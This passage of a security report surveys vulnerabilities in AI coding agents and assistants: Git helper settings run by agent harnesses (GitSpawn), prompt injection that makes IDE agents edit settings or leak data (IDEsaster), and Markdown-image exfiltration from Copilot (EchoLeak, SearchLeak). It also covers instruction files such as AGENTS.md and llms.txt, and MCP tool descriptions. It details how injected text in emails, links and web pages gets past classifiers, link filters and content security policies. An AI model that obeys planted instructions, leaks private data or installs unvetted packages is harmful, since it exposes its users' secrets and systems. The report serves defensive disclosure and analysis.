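CVE-2026-1669, published on 11 February 2026, covers the use of external storage in a model file. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-1669* (2026), a malicious file could make Keras read any location that the user's account could read and load the bytes into the model's weights.

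Getting the data out was harder than at Hugging Face, because the attacker had to see the model's output or obtain a copy of the model after the victim saved it again. A service that loads customers' models and returns predictions might reveal the output, and a user who adapts a model and shares the result might supply the copy. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the flaw the day after publication, according to GCVE (2026).

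Keras has a safe mode for loading untrusted models. Users who turned it on could reasonably have believed that they were protected, but it did not prevent this attack. Safe mode controls how Keras reconstructs objects from a file, a process that can run code. It did not apply to reading weights, which looks harmless to anyone who assumes that weights are only numbers.

The Keras advisory was published before the Hugging Face incident, so the agent could have learned from it that external storage leaks files. The attack alone therefore does not establish that the agent worked out the danger from a specification.

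Keras's developers released a fix in versions 3.12.1 and 3.13.2. According to the release notes, reproduced in NewReleases' *pypi keras 3.12.1*, Keras now disallows external links in HDF5 files and verifies that groups and datasets are local. The fix appears to have been incomplete, because two more records followed.

The next vulnerability involved virtual datasets, a feature that presents data from several HDF5 files as one array. A weather station could keep each day's measurements in a separate file and use a virtual dataset to show the whole year. The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-12480 Detail* (2026) attributes the problem to an incomplete fix for CVE-2026-1669. Keras's new checks did not test whether a dataset was virtual, so a malicious model could still load its weights from another HDF5 file on the victim's computer.

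The third record concerned external links, which are entries in one HDF5 file that point to a group or dataset in another. GitLab's advisory had named external links alongside external storage in February, and the developers had written helper functions to reject them. NVD's *CVE-2026-9335 Detail* (2026) reports that two parts of Keras, a tool for editing model files and the function that loads weights, bypassed those helpers.

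| Record | Published | Documented feature | What went wrong in Keras | What a malicious model could read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-1669 | 11 February 2026 | External raw storage | Keras followed the reference when it loaded weights | Any file that the user could read |
| CVE-2026-12480 | 1 July 2026 | Virtual datasets | The new checks did not cover this feature | Other HDF5 files |
| CVE-2026-9335 | 2 August 2026 | External links | Two parts of the program bypassed the checks | Other HDF5 files |

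The later flaws gave an attacker access to fewer files than the original one, because virtual datasets and external links lead only to other HDF5 files. An attacker could not use them to read most password files or source code, but could still read confidential research data or unreleased models that a company keeps in HDF5.

Blocking one feature can leave others that allow the same attack. An attacker who can't use HDF5's external storage to make a program open another file may be able to use a virtual dataset instead. Foxit's fix for one PDF credential leak was incomplete in the same way. In both cases, the developers addressed only the feature reported to them.

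The external link flaw has a different cause. Keras's developers knew about the feature and had code to reject it, but some parts of the program didn't call that code. A complete list of dangerous features would not have prevented the flaw, because the developers also needed to find every place where Keras opened an HDF5 file and make sure each one applied the checks.

A single control inside the HDF5 library could address both problems, since every read passes through the library. Heber and Pourmal report that the maintainers of h5py, the usual Python package for opening HDF5 files, considered checking each dataset for external storage, which they found possible but laborious. The maintainers had no direct way to enforce a policy, so they asked HDF5's developers for one. Their request covers external storage, external links and virtual datasets. The audit describes this control as a proposal,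 and until it exists, each application's developers have to write their own checks and keep them complete.

According to the notes in NewReleases' *github keras-team/keras v3.12.2*, Keras now disallows external links and virtual datasets and applies the same checks to its older model files. Version 3.14.1 contains the same changes. Both versions were already available when NVD published the second and third records, so users who updated promptly were protected before most people could read about the flaws.

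### An ordinary path bug for comparison

OSV's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026), published on 24 July, less than two weeks after the intrusion, describes another way to read local files through a dataset. The flaw is in Datasets, a Hugging Face library for loading and sharing data. Some datasets consist of a folder of files, such as photographs, and metadata that gives a file name for each item. The library combined each name with the folder's location without properly checking the name first, so a crafted name could lead out of the folder to any file that the user could read. The library would then copy that file into the dataset when the user saved the dataset or uploaded it to Hugging Face.

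The harm resembles that in the HDF5 case, but the file name in the metadata is meant to identify a file in the dataset's own folder. A legitimate dataset has no need to name a file outside that folder, so the developers could add the missing check without taking anything away from ordinary users.

External raw storage is meant to let an HDF5 file use data stored outside it. A legitimate reference and a malicious one can look the same, so a program can distinguish them only if someone has decided which locations the file's author may use. Keras's developers avoided that decision by refusing such features altogether, which also affects people whose model files used them legitimately.

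This difference is hard to see in the public records. NVD lists the Keras external-link flaw as path traversal, the standard category for failing to keep a file path inside a permitted folder, and OSV lists the Datasets bug under the same category.

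## Disclosures about coding agents: Git settings and editor features

External references in HDF5 can make a program read the wrong file. Helper settings in developer tools can do more harm, because whoever writes the setting chooses a program to run. Security researcher Ari Marzouk published a large set of findings about such settings in coding agents in December 2025, and the company Manifold Security published a second large set in September 2026. In both, a person attacks the agent by supplying a hostile folder or hostile text.

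In the attacks Manifold describes, the harness starts the attacker's program through Git, which is the software route. Marzouk's begin with the model route, where hostile text leads the model to edit a file, and the code editor then acts on the file's contents.

### Why Git runs programs that a project names

A Git repository is a folder that holds a project's files and a hidden subfolder named .git, where Git keeps the project's history and a configuration file. According to Sonar, which makes code-checking tools, Git reads settings for the whole computer, then for the user, then for the repository, and each level overrides the one before. This lets a programmer use a work email address in one project and a private address in another, but it also means that a file inside a project folder can override the user's own settings.

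Some of these are helper settings, including core.fsmonitor, which is meant to speed up Git. Git often has to work out which files have changed, and checking every file in a very large project is slow. Since version 2.16, released in January 2018, Git has let users name a helper that identifies the changed files. According to Git's 2022 documentation, the helper had to list every changed file but could also list unchanged ones. If the helper failed, Git checked every file itself.

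Git runs the helper with the permissions of whoever is using Git. Suppose the contractor sends the company a folder of source code instead of a report, and the configuration file inside names a program that the contractor wrote. When an employee opens the folder and uses Git to see which files have changed, Git runs the contractor's program, which can read, change or delete anything the employee can.

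The attack requires a folder that arrives with its .git subfolder intact, for example in a zip archive or on a shared drive. Programmers normally clone a repository instead. Git then downloads the files and history but creates a new configuration file on the recipient's computer, so the sender's settings aren't copied.

### The 2022 advisory

The security researcher Justin Steven studied this problem in 2021 and published an advisory, *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor*, in March 2022. It explains why core.fsmonitor is more useful to an attacker than Git's many other settings that name a program to run. Most of those take effect only when the user does something specific, such as connecting to a server, but Git runs the core.fsmonitor helper during many everyday operations, including `git status`.

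According to Steven's advisory, Git has a vulnerability if a server can tamper with the .git folder on a user's computer during a clone, but it is working as designed if somebody runs it inside a folder that an attacker prepared. Git's developers fixed a flaw of the first kind in 2014. For the second, Steven blamed any other software that runs Git automatically on a folder the user has no reason to trust. He had the strong impression that Git's security team agreed, and the team had no plans to change the behaviour.

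Some of the vendors he contacted disagreed, arguing that running Git on an untrusted folder should be safe and that Git's developers should make it so. Steven saw the appeal of a single fix in Git but doubted that it was possible.

His advisory quotes a 2017 discussion on Git's mailing list that shows the difficulty. One participant imagined a user of a shared computer who sets a repository's pager, the program that displays long output one screen at a time, to a destructive command. The user then complains to the system administrator that Git is behaving strangely. When the administrator runs Git in that repository to investigate, the command runs with the administrator's credentials, which puts the administrator in the same position as Hardy's compiler.

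Someone replying on the list agreed that the danger was real but pointed out two obstacles to fixing it. If developers had to mark each dangerous setting, they would probably miss one or add a new one without marking it. If Git stopped accepting certain settings from repositories by default, many people who relied on them would be affected. Operators of LaTeX websites had faced the first obstacle when they tried to list every forbidden command.

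Git's developers sometimes treated the effect of a documented setting as a vulnerability. GitHub's *Git security vulnerability announced* (2022), published a month after Steven's advisory, concerned computers with several users. One user could place a .git folder in a shared location above another user's working folder, and Git would find it and apply its settings, including core.fsmonitor. The new version of Git stops searching when it reaches a folder that belongs to somebody else. Although the setting behaved as documented, the victim had never chosen to open the attacker's repository, so the developers could block this case without affecting normal projects. Checking who owns a folder does not help with a zip archive, because the unpacked files belong to the person who unpacked them.

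Steven also found a way for a clone to deliver hostile settings. Git refuses to store a .git folder inside a repository's history, but it will store a subfolder containing a bare repository, which has the same internal files without the surrounding project. Anyone who cloned the outer project and then used Git inside that subfolder would activate the hostile settings. Git 2.38.0, released in October 2022, added an option to reject these embedded repositories, but it is off by default.

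Code editors were among the most exposed programs, because many of them run Git as soon as someone opens a folder, in order to display its status. Their developers responded very differently:

- Microsoft changed Visual Studio Code in December 2021 so that it does not run Git until the user has said that the folder is trustworthy.
- JetBrains introduced a similar check in its editors the same month.
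- GitHub reportedly had no plans to fix its Atom editor.
- Microsoft's separate product Visual Studio was still vulnerable when Steven published. In its 2019 version, an attack could succeed even if the user saw a warning and chose not to open the project.

Some command-line prompts had the same problem because they display the state of the current project, so just moving into a hostile folder could start the attacker's program. By the spring of 2022, developers of tools that ran Git automatically could read a public account of the danger and of two working fixes.

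### GitSpawn

Coding agents brought the problem back. When a user opens a project in an agent, the harness typically runs Git to find out which branch, or line of development, the user is working on and which files have changed. It includes the results in the text the model receives at the start of a session, so the model doesn't have to look them up. This means Git runs on the folder before anyone has asked the agent to do anything.

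On 1 September 2026, Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published the GitSpawn findings, eight ways to run an attacker's program through Git in seven agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Goose, Grok Build, Hermes Agent and Qwen Code. Heaton (2026), in *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it*, quotes Rosales as saying that the flaw lies "in the ordinary plumbing underneath" and not in the model.

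The agents ran the program at different times. Claude Code ran it before the user had accepted the trust prompt, which asks whether the folder's contents are safe to work with. Qwen Code ran it before the user had logged in, and Grok Build ran it at the first keystroke. Goose was vulnerable when the user started a code review, and Debian's *CVE-2026-72718* states that the command ran before Goose contacted a model. Accounts of Hermes Agent differ slightly. VulnCheck's *Hermes Agent 0.18.2* describes an attack that starts once the user has sent any message, while HOL's *CVE-2026-71963*, a security vendor's analysis of the fix, says the attack starts before the first prompt.

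The agents' sandboxes and approval prompts did not help because they apply to commands that the model requests, whereas here the harness itself started Git, which then started the helper. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) quotes Rosales as writing, "The permission model never sees it." OpenAI's description of the Codex flaw, reproduced in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026), likewise says that the helper ran outside the command sandbox with the user's privileges and without an approval prompt.

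Claude Code could also run a stranger's command because of an ordinary bug involving the same configuration file. According to Corgea's *Claude Code vulnerable to arbitrary code execution*, Claude Code used to read the user's email address from Git's settings and insert it into a command without checking it, so an attacker could hide another command in the address. Like the path bug in Hugging Face's Datasets library, this one could be fixed without removing a feature, whereas the whole purpose of core.fsmonitor is to run the program it names.

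### What the vendors did

Manifold sent its eight reports between 26 June and 20 July 2026. According to paddo, vendors marked five of them as duplicates, meaning they already had a report or an internal ticket about the same problem, so the flaw was evidently not hard to find. The table combines paddo's account with grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents*.

| Finding | Vendor's response | State when Manifold published |
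|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, at startup | Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of one from the same day | Fixed in 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, cloud review command | Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of an internal ticket | Open in 2.1.252 |
| Codex | OpenAI published three CVEs | Fixed in the command-line and desktop versions |
| Cursor | Cursor's developers closed the report as a duplicate | Fixed |
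| Goose | The developers acknowledged the report | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Grok Build | xAI closed the report as a duplicate of one it had labelled "informative" | Open in 1.0.13 |
| Hermes Agent | Manifold received no assessment after six attempts at contact | Open in 0.21.0 |
| Qwen Code | Alibaba accepted the report | Open in 0.22.3 |

Some vendors responded quickly. Anthropic fixed the startup problem in three days, according to grith. Goose's CVE appeared on 10 August (OSV, *CVE-2026-72718*, 2026), three weeks before Manifold's post.

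Anthropic had already fixed the startup problem once. In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, Nizry reported for Sonar that Claude Code checked a project's Git status before showing its trust prompt. Anthropic removed that check in version 2.0.34, but a later version still ran several other Git commands before the prompt. Nizry found that these could be exploited through the setting that names the program Git uses to verify digital signatures. Claude Code's project settings had a similar weakness, since they could name commands that ran before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic had fixed all of these problems by 16 December 2025, but six months later Rosales reported core.fsmonitor again.

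Paddo argues that Anthropic came to rely on removing dangerous settings from individual Git calls, whereas Visual Studio Code doesn't run Git until the user trusts the folder. Under Anthropic's approach, every new feature that runs Git needs the same protection. The cloud review command, which sends code to Anthropic's servers for checking, was added after the first repairs, and Rosales found that it accepted a dangerous setting that the harness did not remove. Paddo's explanation is based on Manifold's description of the flaw, not on Claude Code's source code, but it fits the sequence of repairs. The flaw also resembles the external-link flaw in Keras.

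The number of settings makes the task harder. Each of OpenAI's three CVEs concerns a different setting. One is core.fsmonitor, and another tells Git where to find hooks, which are programs it runs at certain moments, such as before saving a change. The third CVE, described in Enginsight's *CVE-2026-19593*, involved filters, which are programs that convert files as Git processes them. It affected only Codex Desktop and, again, required no interaction with a model. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026), Satoki Tsuji of Ikotas Labs found that flaw for Pwn2Own, a hacking competition, and reported it on 2 June.

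Hermes Agent's developers tried to fix the whole group at once, merging a fix on 2 September, the day after Manifold published. HOL lists seven places where the harness ran Git automatically, and reports that the developers tested ten ways for a repository to make Git run a program and blocked all ten. Two of the ten involve programs that Git uses when it displays changes, and each had to be turned off separately. When HOL wrote its analysis, the fix was in the source code but not yet in a numbered release, so people who installed the latest release were still exposed.

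Claude Code has also changed since the disclosure. Paddo tested version 2.1.259 with a harmless helper that would have written to a file if it ran. Claude Code did not run the helper, but plain Git did in the same folder. On 9 September, grith searched the program files of versions 2.1.263 to 2.1.266 and found text that turns off core.fsmonitor and hooks when Claude Code runs Git. The company concludes that Anthropic now protects every Git call, but the presence of the text doesn't prove that every call uses it. Rosales has said only that the cloud review finding involves a different setting, without naming it, so neither check establishes that Anthropic has closed that path.

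Grith, which sells software for confining agents, also tested the option that Git introduced in 2022 to block hidden bare repositories. Steven had urged users to turn it on. The option blocked those repositories but did not protect against an ordinary repository that arrived with hostile settings, so a user who had followed the best-known advice from 2022 would still have been vulnerable to GitSpawn. Turning off core.fsmonitor for the individual Git command stopped the attack.

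### How much danger GitSpawn demonstrated

Rosales's demonstrations show that the attack worked in the versions he named. They all used a zip file, and he said that cloning a hostile repository does not trigger the attack. This limits the risk, since most programmers get most of their code by cloning. The limit matters less for agents, because people do give an agent an unfamiliar folder from a client or colleague and ask what it contains. Heaton advises teams to stop doing this.

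Nobody has published an estimate of how often this leads to an attack. OffSeq found no reports of exploitation of the hooks flaw in Codex Desktop in sources indexed up to 1 December 2026 (*CVE-2026-19590*), and HOL found none for Hermes Agent. These findings are only mildly reassuring, because a helper that starts during a routine Git call shows the user no prompt and leaves nothing in the conversation with the model, so a victim might have nothing to report.

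Products outside Manifold's seven can also be unsafe. One example is Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent. According to a separate record listed by Vulners, Zed versions before 0.227.1 ran the core.fsmonitor helper when someone opened a hostile folder, even in the mode Zed provides for untrusted projects.

### IDEsaster

In GitSpawn, the folder arrives with the dangerous setting already in it. Marzouk's *IDEsaster* (2025) examined what happens when the agent writes the setting itself. It covered agents that work inside an integrated development environment (IDE), a code editor with built-in tools for checking and running programs. It reported more than 30 vulnerabilities in such products, 24 of which received CVEs. Every product he tested was affected, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Roo Code.

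The attacks start with prompt injection. If the model follows the injected instructions, it edits a file in the project, which is routine for a coding agent. The editor then responds to the new content as documented. Marzouk focused on three features.

**Remote JSON schemas** help people write configuration files. JSON is a common text format for settings and data, and a schema describes what a particular JSON file may contain, so the editor can suggest the next field or underline a misspelt one. A file can give the web address of its schema, and the editor downloads the schema automatically. If an agent has read private data earlier in the session, it can write a schema address containing that data into a file. The editor's request then delivers the data to whoever runs the server. The agent has sent information out of the company without using a network tool, so a rule that requires approval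 for network access would not apply.

**Editor settings that name an executable** work like Git's core.fsmonitor. For example, an editor that checks PHP code needs to know where PHP is installed, which differs between computers, so a project can store the location in its settings. If an agent can write to the settings file, anyone whose text the model follows can choose which program the editor starts. Agents commonly ask for approval before running a command but not before editing a file inside the project, so the edit can cause a program to run without the user being asked.

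**Multi-root workspaces** let a programmer open several folders as one project, such as a website and the separate library it uses. The editor stores the list of folders in a workspace file, which can also contain settings. Because the user chooses this file's name and location, a vendor that protects the usual settings file can still miss this one. Agents can often edit anything inside the project without asking permission, so an agent that can add a folder to the list can give itself the same access to that folder.

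The last two attacks work only if the agent can save files without asking. A user who reviewed every edit could stop them, if they recognised a changed program location as dangerous among the other edits. Many products allowed edits inside the project by default because approving each one would be tiresome.

Cursor and Roo Code received CVEs for attacks using each of the three features. GitHub Copilot received CVEs for attacks using executable settings and multi-root workspaces. Anthropic addressed the attacks on Claude Code with a security warning, which keeps the features in place and leaves the decision to the user.

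Every product tested was vulnerable, but the products were not independent. Many are built on Visual Studio Code or run inside it, so they inherit its features, and one documented feature can produce a separate vulnerability in each. The 30 findings therefore represent far fewer than 30 different mistakes. They also cover only particular versions of products that Marzouk selected, so an untested agent could be better or worse. They do not measure how often models follow hostile text in everyday work.

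Marzouk says vendors left the editor out of their threat model, the list of things a developer assumes an attacker might do. They examined the AI model and the tools they had added, but treated the editor's own features as safe because those had been there for years. He argues for reassessing old features with agents in mind, an approach he calls "Secure for AI".

The history of Git supports most of this argument, but editor developers had considered hostile settings, and Visual Studio Code added its trust prompt in response. The prompt appears when the user opens a folder, and its design assumes that any later changes will come from the user. That assumption fails when an agent can also edit the files. A programmer can correctly judge a company's own project to be safe and trust it, and an hour later the agent can read a hostile web page and change the project's settings to use a program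 chosen by an attacker. The editor accepts the new setting because the programmer has already trusted the folder.

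## Disclosures about assistants: remote images, instruction files and tool connections

Marzouk's remote-schema attack extracted private data because a code editor automatically downloads the schema that a file names. Chat assistants have long had the same weakness with remote images. Agents also read files that projects and websites publish for them, and many connect to tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Researchers have published attacks or warnings about all three features. Researchers testing products demonstrated the attacks, all of which target the agent or assistant.

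### Pictures that carry data

Chat assistants usually write their answers in Markdown, a text markup in which a few punctuation marks produce headings, links and images. A Markdown image contains an address, and the program that displays the answer, such as a browser, downloads the picture from there. The server receives the whole address, including anything added to the end. Websites ordinarily use this for things like requesting a picture in a particular size.

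Suppose the manager asks an assistant about the contractor's project, and the assistant reads an email containing instructions the contractor planted. If the model follows them, its answer includes an image with an address that points to the contractor's server and ends with a figure from the payroll table. The manager's browser requests the image, and the contractor reads the figure in the server's log. The attack begins in the model route, because it works only if the model obeys the planted text, but the browser sends the data as part of loading an image normally.

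Microsoft fixed a leak of this kind in Bing Chat in June 2023. The fix included a content security policy, which is a website's list of the servers from which the browser may load a page's content. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* notes that the policy still allowed images from a few trusted addresses, including Bing's own, because Bing Chat could create pictures.

Links can leak data in the same way if the user clicks them. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. Researchers discovered the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. Amazon solved a similar problem in its business assistant by no longer displaying links.

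### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, documents and chats. Software searches this material for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but they can add to the material it searches by emailing an employee.

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak whatever it had retrieved. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and Aim disclosed it on 11 June under the name EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account. The attack worked when the victim asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email, even if they hadn't opened the email or clicked anything. To make retrieval likely, the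 researchers wrote a long message with sections on common office topics and repeated their instructions in each one.

The attack had to get past four safeguards.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for planted instructions | Keeping hostile text away from the model | The email seemed to address its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| A filter on links and images in Copilot's answers | Removing addresses outside the organisation | The filter missed another way of writing them that Markdown also supports |
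| The content security policy | Stopping the browser from loading images from unapproved servers | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch content from any address |
| Copilot's references to its sources | Showing users where an answer came from | The email asked its reader not to refer to it |

Markdown permits images from any server and offers several ways to write a link, so both the image and the unusual notation were valid. The flaw was in the filter, which recognised only some of the documented forms. Keras's first fix was incomplete in the same way, covering external storage but not virtual datasets.

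The content security policy also worked as designed. It approves servers by name and can't account for what an approved server will do on request. Ravia's team searched the approved servers for one that would forward requests. They first found a SharePoint service that worked only if the victim accepted an invitation, then the Teams service, which needed no action from the victim.

Copilot also put an outsider's email and the company's confidential material in the same input. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text directs the model to data outside that text's scope. He compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to fetch things for it. Copilot was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, and the outsider simply used the email to ask it for the most sensitive information available.

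Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public information, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call it the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a production AI system. That overstates its novelty, because the 2024 flaw leaked data from the same product after one click. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak went further by needing no click and defeating several defences at once.

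Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft has since begun removing images and the overlooked form of link from incoming external messages. Its patches reportedly also let companies restrict Copilot's use of outside communications. This restriction protects confidential files, but Copilot can't help with a customer's question if it ignores outside email.

### How Microsoft and Google treated images

In a July 2025 post on prompt injection, Microsoft (2025) distinguished probabilistic defences, such as classifiers, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model writes. Microsoft said it could block image leaks deterministically, and had done so after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported one. It also blocked some untrusted links. EchoLeak showed the limit of such guarantees, because the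 fixed rules in Copilot's link filter and content security policy didn't cover it.

Two days after Aim disclosed EchoLeak, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) stated that Gemini does not display external images, so EchoLeak's image technique doesn't work on it. Gemini still displays links, except those that Google's Safe Browsing service flags as suspicious.

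The security company Checkmarx tested what remained. Its *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* points out that an attacker can set up a new address that Safe Browsing doesn't yet flag. The user would still have to click the link. Google closed Checkmarx's report in October 2025 after four days, with the status "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". Checkmarx found that answer acceptable but wanted Google to warn users. An assistant without links would be much less useful for research, which may be why Google didn't follow Amazon.

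Checkmarx also showed Microsoft that Copilot Chat could leak a secret key through an image after reading a hostile web page, without the user clicking anything. Microsoft replied in November that this did not meet its definition of a vulnerability. It said the attack was unreliable and required several non-default user actions, and that the product displayed warnings. Microsoft also said it assumes that users review and trust the code they run, which suggests that the report concerned the chat feature in a code editor, not Microsoft 365 Copilot.

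The same kind of image leak was therefore a critical vulnerability in one Microsoft product and an accepted risk in another. Google also treats its products differently. It acknowledges that the agent in Antigravity, its agent-based code editor, can be led to leak a user's files through addresses in Markdown. It lists this as a known issue that earns no reward, according to its rules for reporting flaws, which are quoted in a discussion on Brian Lovin's website. Both companies treated the coding tool more leniently, although a programmer's computer often holds passwords and access keys.

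### SearchLeak

A year after EchoLeak, researchers again used an image to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on 15 June, describes an attack that starts with a link instead of an email and targets the Enterprise Search feature.

A link to Copilot's search page can include a query, so employees can share searches. Copilot treated the query as instructions for the model. If a victim clicked an attacker's link, which led to a genuine Microsoft site, Copilot searched the victim's mailbox with the victim's permissions. It then wrote an answer with an image address that contained what it had found. Varonis demonstrated this with an email's subject line, where companies often put security codes.

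Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such images into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished its answer. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived and requested the image immediately, so the data had already been sent when the safeguard ran.

The request also had to go to an approved server. Microsoft's policy allowed requests to Bing, whose image search fetches a picture from an address it is given. Bing's servers therefore contacted the attacker's server and delivered the stolen text.

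Links that contain a search, answers that appear word by word and searching by image are useful features. The safeguard ran too late because of an ordinary bug, which developers can fix by cleaning each part of the answer before displaying it. Passing a stranger's query to the model as an instruction was a design mistake, since the click showed only that the victim wanted to open a page.

The mistake of approving Bing was harder to spot. Bing was already on the list of approved servers for Bing Chat in 2023, and it appears in the Copilot policy that Ravia published in 2025. A reviewer who checked only that each server belonged to a reputable company would have approved it again. Varonis recommends also checking whether an approved server will fetch an address that a user supplies.

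Microsoft assigned the chain CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June and rated it critical, according to The Next Web. The Hacker News article *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports lower numerical scores than that rating suggests, 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the National Vulnerability Database.

Varonis had earlier used the same kind of link against the consumer version of Copilot. It also found another link-based leak, which Microsoft patched in August 2026. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says that Copilot revealed this flaw when researchers questioned it.

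Blocking images does not help when an agent can visit web pages itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that worked when a user had connected the agent to Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions to find private data in the inbox and visit a web address with that data in it. The request came from the agent's servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring software might have no record of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August.

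### Files written for agents

In these attacks, the hostile text was in a place meant for ordinary correspondence or searches. Instruction files exist to guide a model, so a model that follows them does what their authors and users expect.

AGENTS.md is a Markdown file in a project's folder that gives coding agents the project's build steps, tests and style rules. It has no required sections. A harness that supports the convention loads the file automatically. According to the convention's documentation, the file nearest to the code being edited takes precedence over one higher in the folder tree, and the user's explicit request overrides both. An agent will also try to run relevant tests the file lists.

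These rules rank instructions by where they are located, regardless of who wrote them. That suits a company's own project, where colleagues wrote every file. In a folder from the contractor, the same rules make the contractor's text count as project guidance. The convention lets each vendor decide whether the user must trust the folder first and whether the product shows what it has loaded. The vendors of most of the agents that Lee and colleagues studied chose to load such files without notifying the user.

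Websites have a counterpart called llms.txt. Jeremy Howard of Answer.AI proposed it in September 2024, and rud.is (2026) describes its format. It is a Markdown file at the top level of a website that gives the project's name, a short summary and links to useful pages. A companion file, llms-full.txt, contains the full text of those pages. An agent can use these files to find the right documentation without working through the whole site.

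The llms.txt convention is a proposal, not a formal internet standard. Common Crawl, which archives the public web, notes that llms.txt "grants nothing and blocks nothing". The convention also provides no way to sign a file or check its integrity, and webhosting.today (2026) calls it a trusted channel without a security model. An agent can therefore identify which site a file came from, but can't verify that the site's owner wrote it or that its contents are still correct.

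Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* found that 44.9 per cent of llms.txt files listed an address where agents could connect to a service, which the llms.txt proposal doesn't mention. A small share contained instructions to the model reading them.

### The llms.txt study of September 2026

*AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) summarises a study by researchers at an Israeli startup of what happens when one of these files contains a mistake. The researchers scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found 8,265 llms.txt and llms-full.txt files. Of these files, 120 contained the name of a software package or web domain that nobody had registered. Each was on a different site, so the problem affected just under 2 per cent of the domains.

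The researchers registered a handful of these names and published packages under them. Any computer that ran one of the packages contacted the researchers' server. The first contact came within an hour, from a Fortune 500 company. A few dozen followed, some from other Fortune 500 companies and others from startups. The packages also recorded which programs had started each installation, and the agents among them included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

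The few dozen responses may have come from a smaller number of companies, because one company can produce several. The share of agents that installed a package is unknown, because nobody knows how many read the files and installed nothing. The responses do show that agents inside large companies installed packages whose publisher the companies had never vetted.

No one had planted hostile instructions, a difference from prompt injection that Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, stressed in remarks quoted by a commenter on Schneier's post. A real company's documentation can be harmless when written and become dangerous later, when a package or domain is abandoned and a stranger claims its name. In one of the study's cases, the installation command came from the software vendor Clerk's instruction file. A filter that looks for malicious text would have found nothing wrong, because the only problem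 was that the package name was missing from the registry.

The llms.txt convention is only for publishing a guide to a site. The site's owner made the first mistake by publishing a package name that the company didn't control. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists outdated, incorrect and AI-invented documentation as possible causes. The package registry then gave the name to the first person who requested it, as registries normally do. The agent then installed the package with its user's permissions, without checking who had published it. "Agents treat vendor docs as ground truth and don't question them", Hertz said, and the people supervising them don't either, he added.

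Other data suggest that agents seldom read these files. Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites* found that 28 per cent of the sites in its sample published an llms.txt file and that 97 per cent of those files received no visits in May 2026. Claude Code was the second most frequent named AI tool among visitors to the rest. But coding agents look for documentation when they are about to install something, so even a rarely visited file can attract the visitors an attacker wants.

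The installation records can show which program installed a package, but not where the agent found the name. If the company's ordinary documentation contained the same mistake, some of the agents may never have opened llms.txt, and correcting that file alone would leave the danger in place.

### What MCP asks users to trust

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 so developers would not have to build a separate connection between every model and every tool. A program called an MCP server offers tools for tasks such as looking up an invoice or searching a project's history, and any harness that supports the protocol can use them.

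The server supplies a plain-language description of each tool, and the harness includes it in the model's input so that the model can choose the right tool. The server's author can therefore put text in the model's input even if the model never uses the tool. Hostile instructions in a description can influence the rest of the session, much like those in an instruction file.

The MCP specification says that harnesses should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and must get the user's consent before running a tool. It also states that the protocol can't enforce these principles, so they protect users only if each product implements them.

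A user's consent can also go out of date. Microsoft (2025) warned in an April article on MCP that a tool can change after a user approves it and then perform actions it never declared, including sending data out. The protocol allows servers to update their tools, which is how developers fix and improve them. Applying the old approval to the new version is a mistake. Visual Studio Code's trust prompt has the same weakness when an agent edits a folder that the user has already trusted.

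To use a server on their own computer, users add an entry to the harness's settings that names the program to start and its command-line options. The harness runs that program with the user's permissions and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. The entry is therefore a helper setting, like Git's core.fsmonitor.

### The flaws in the reference Git server

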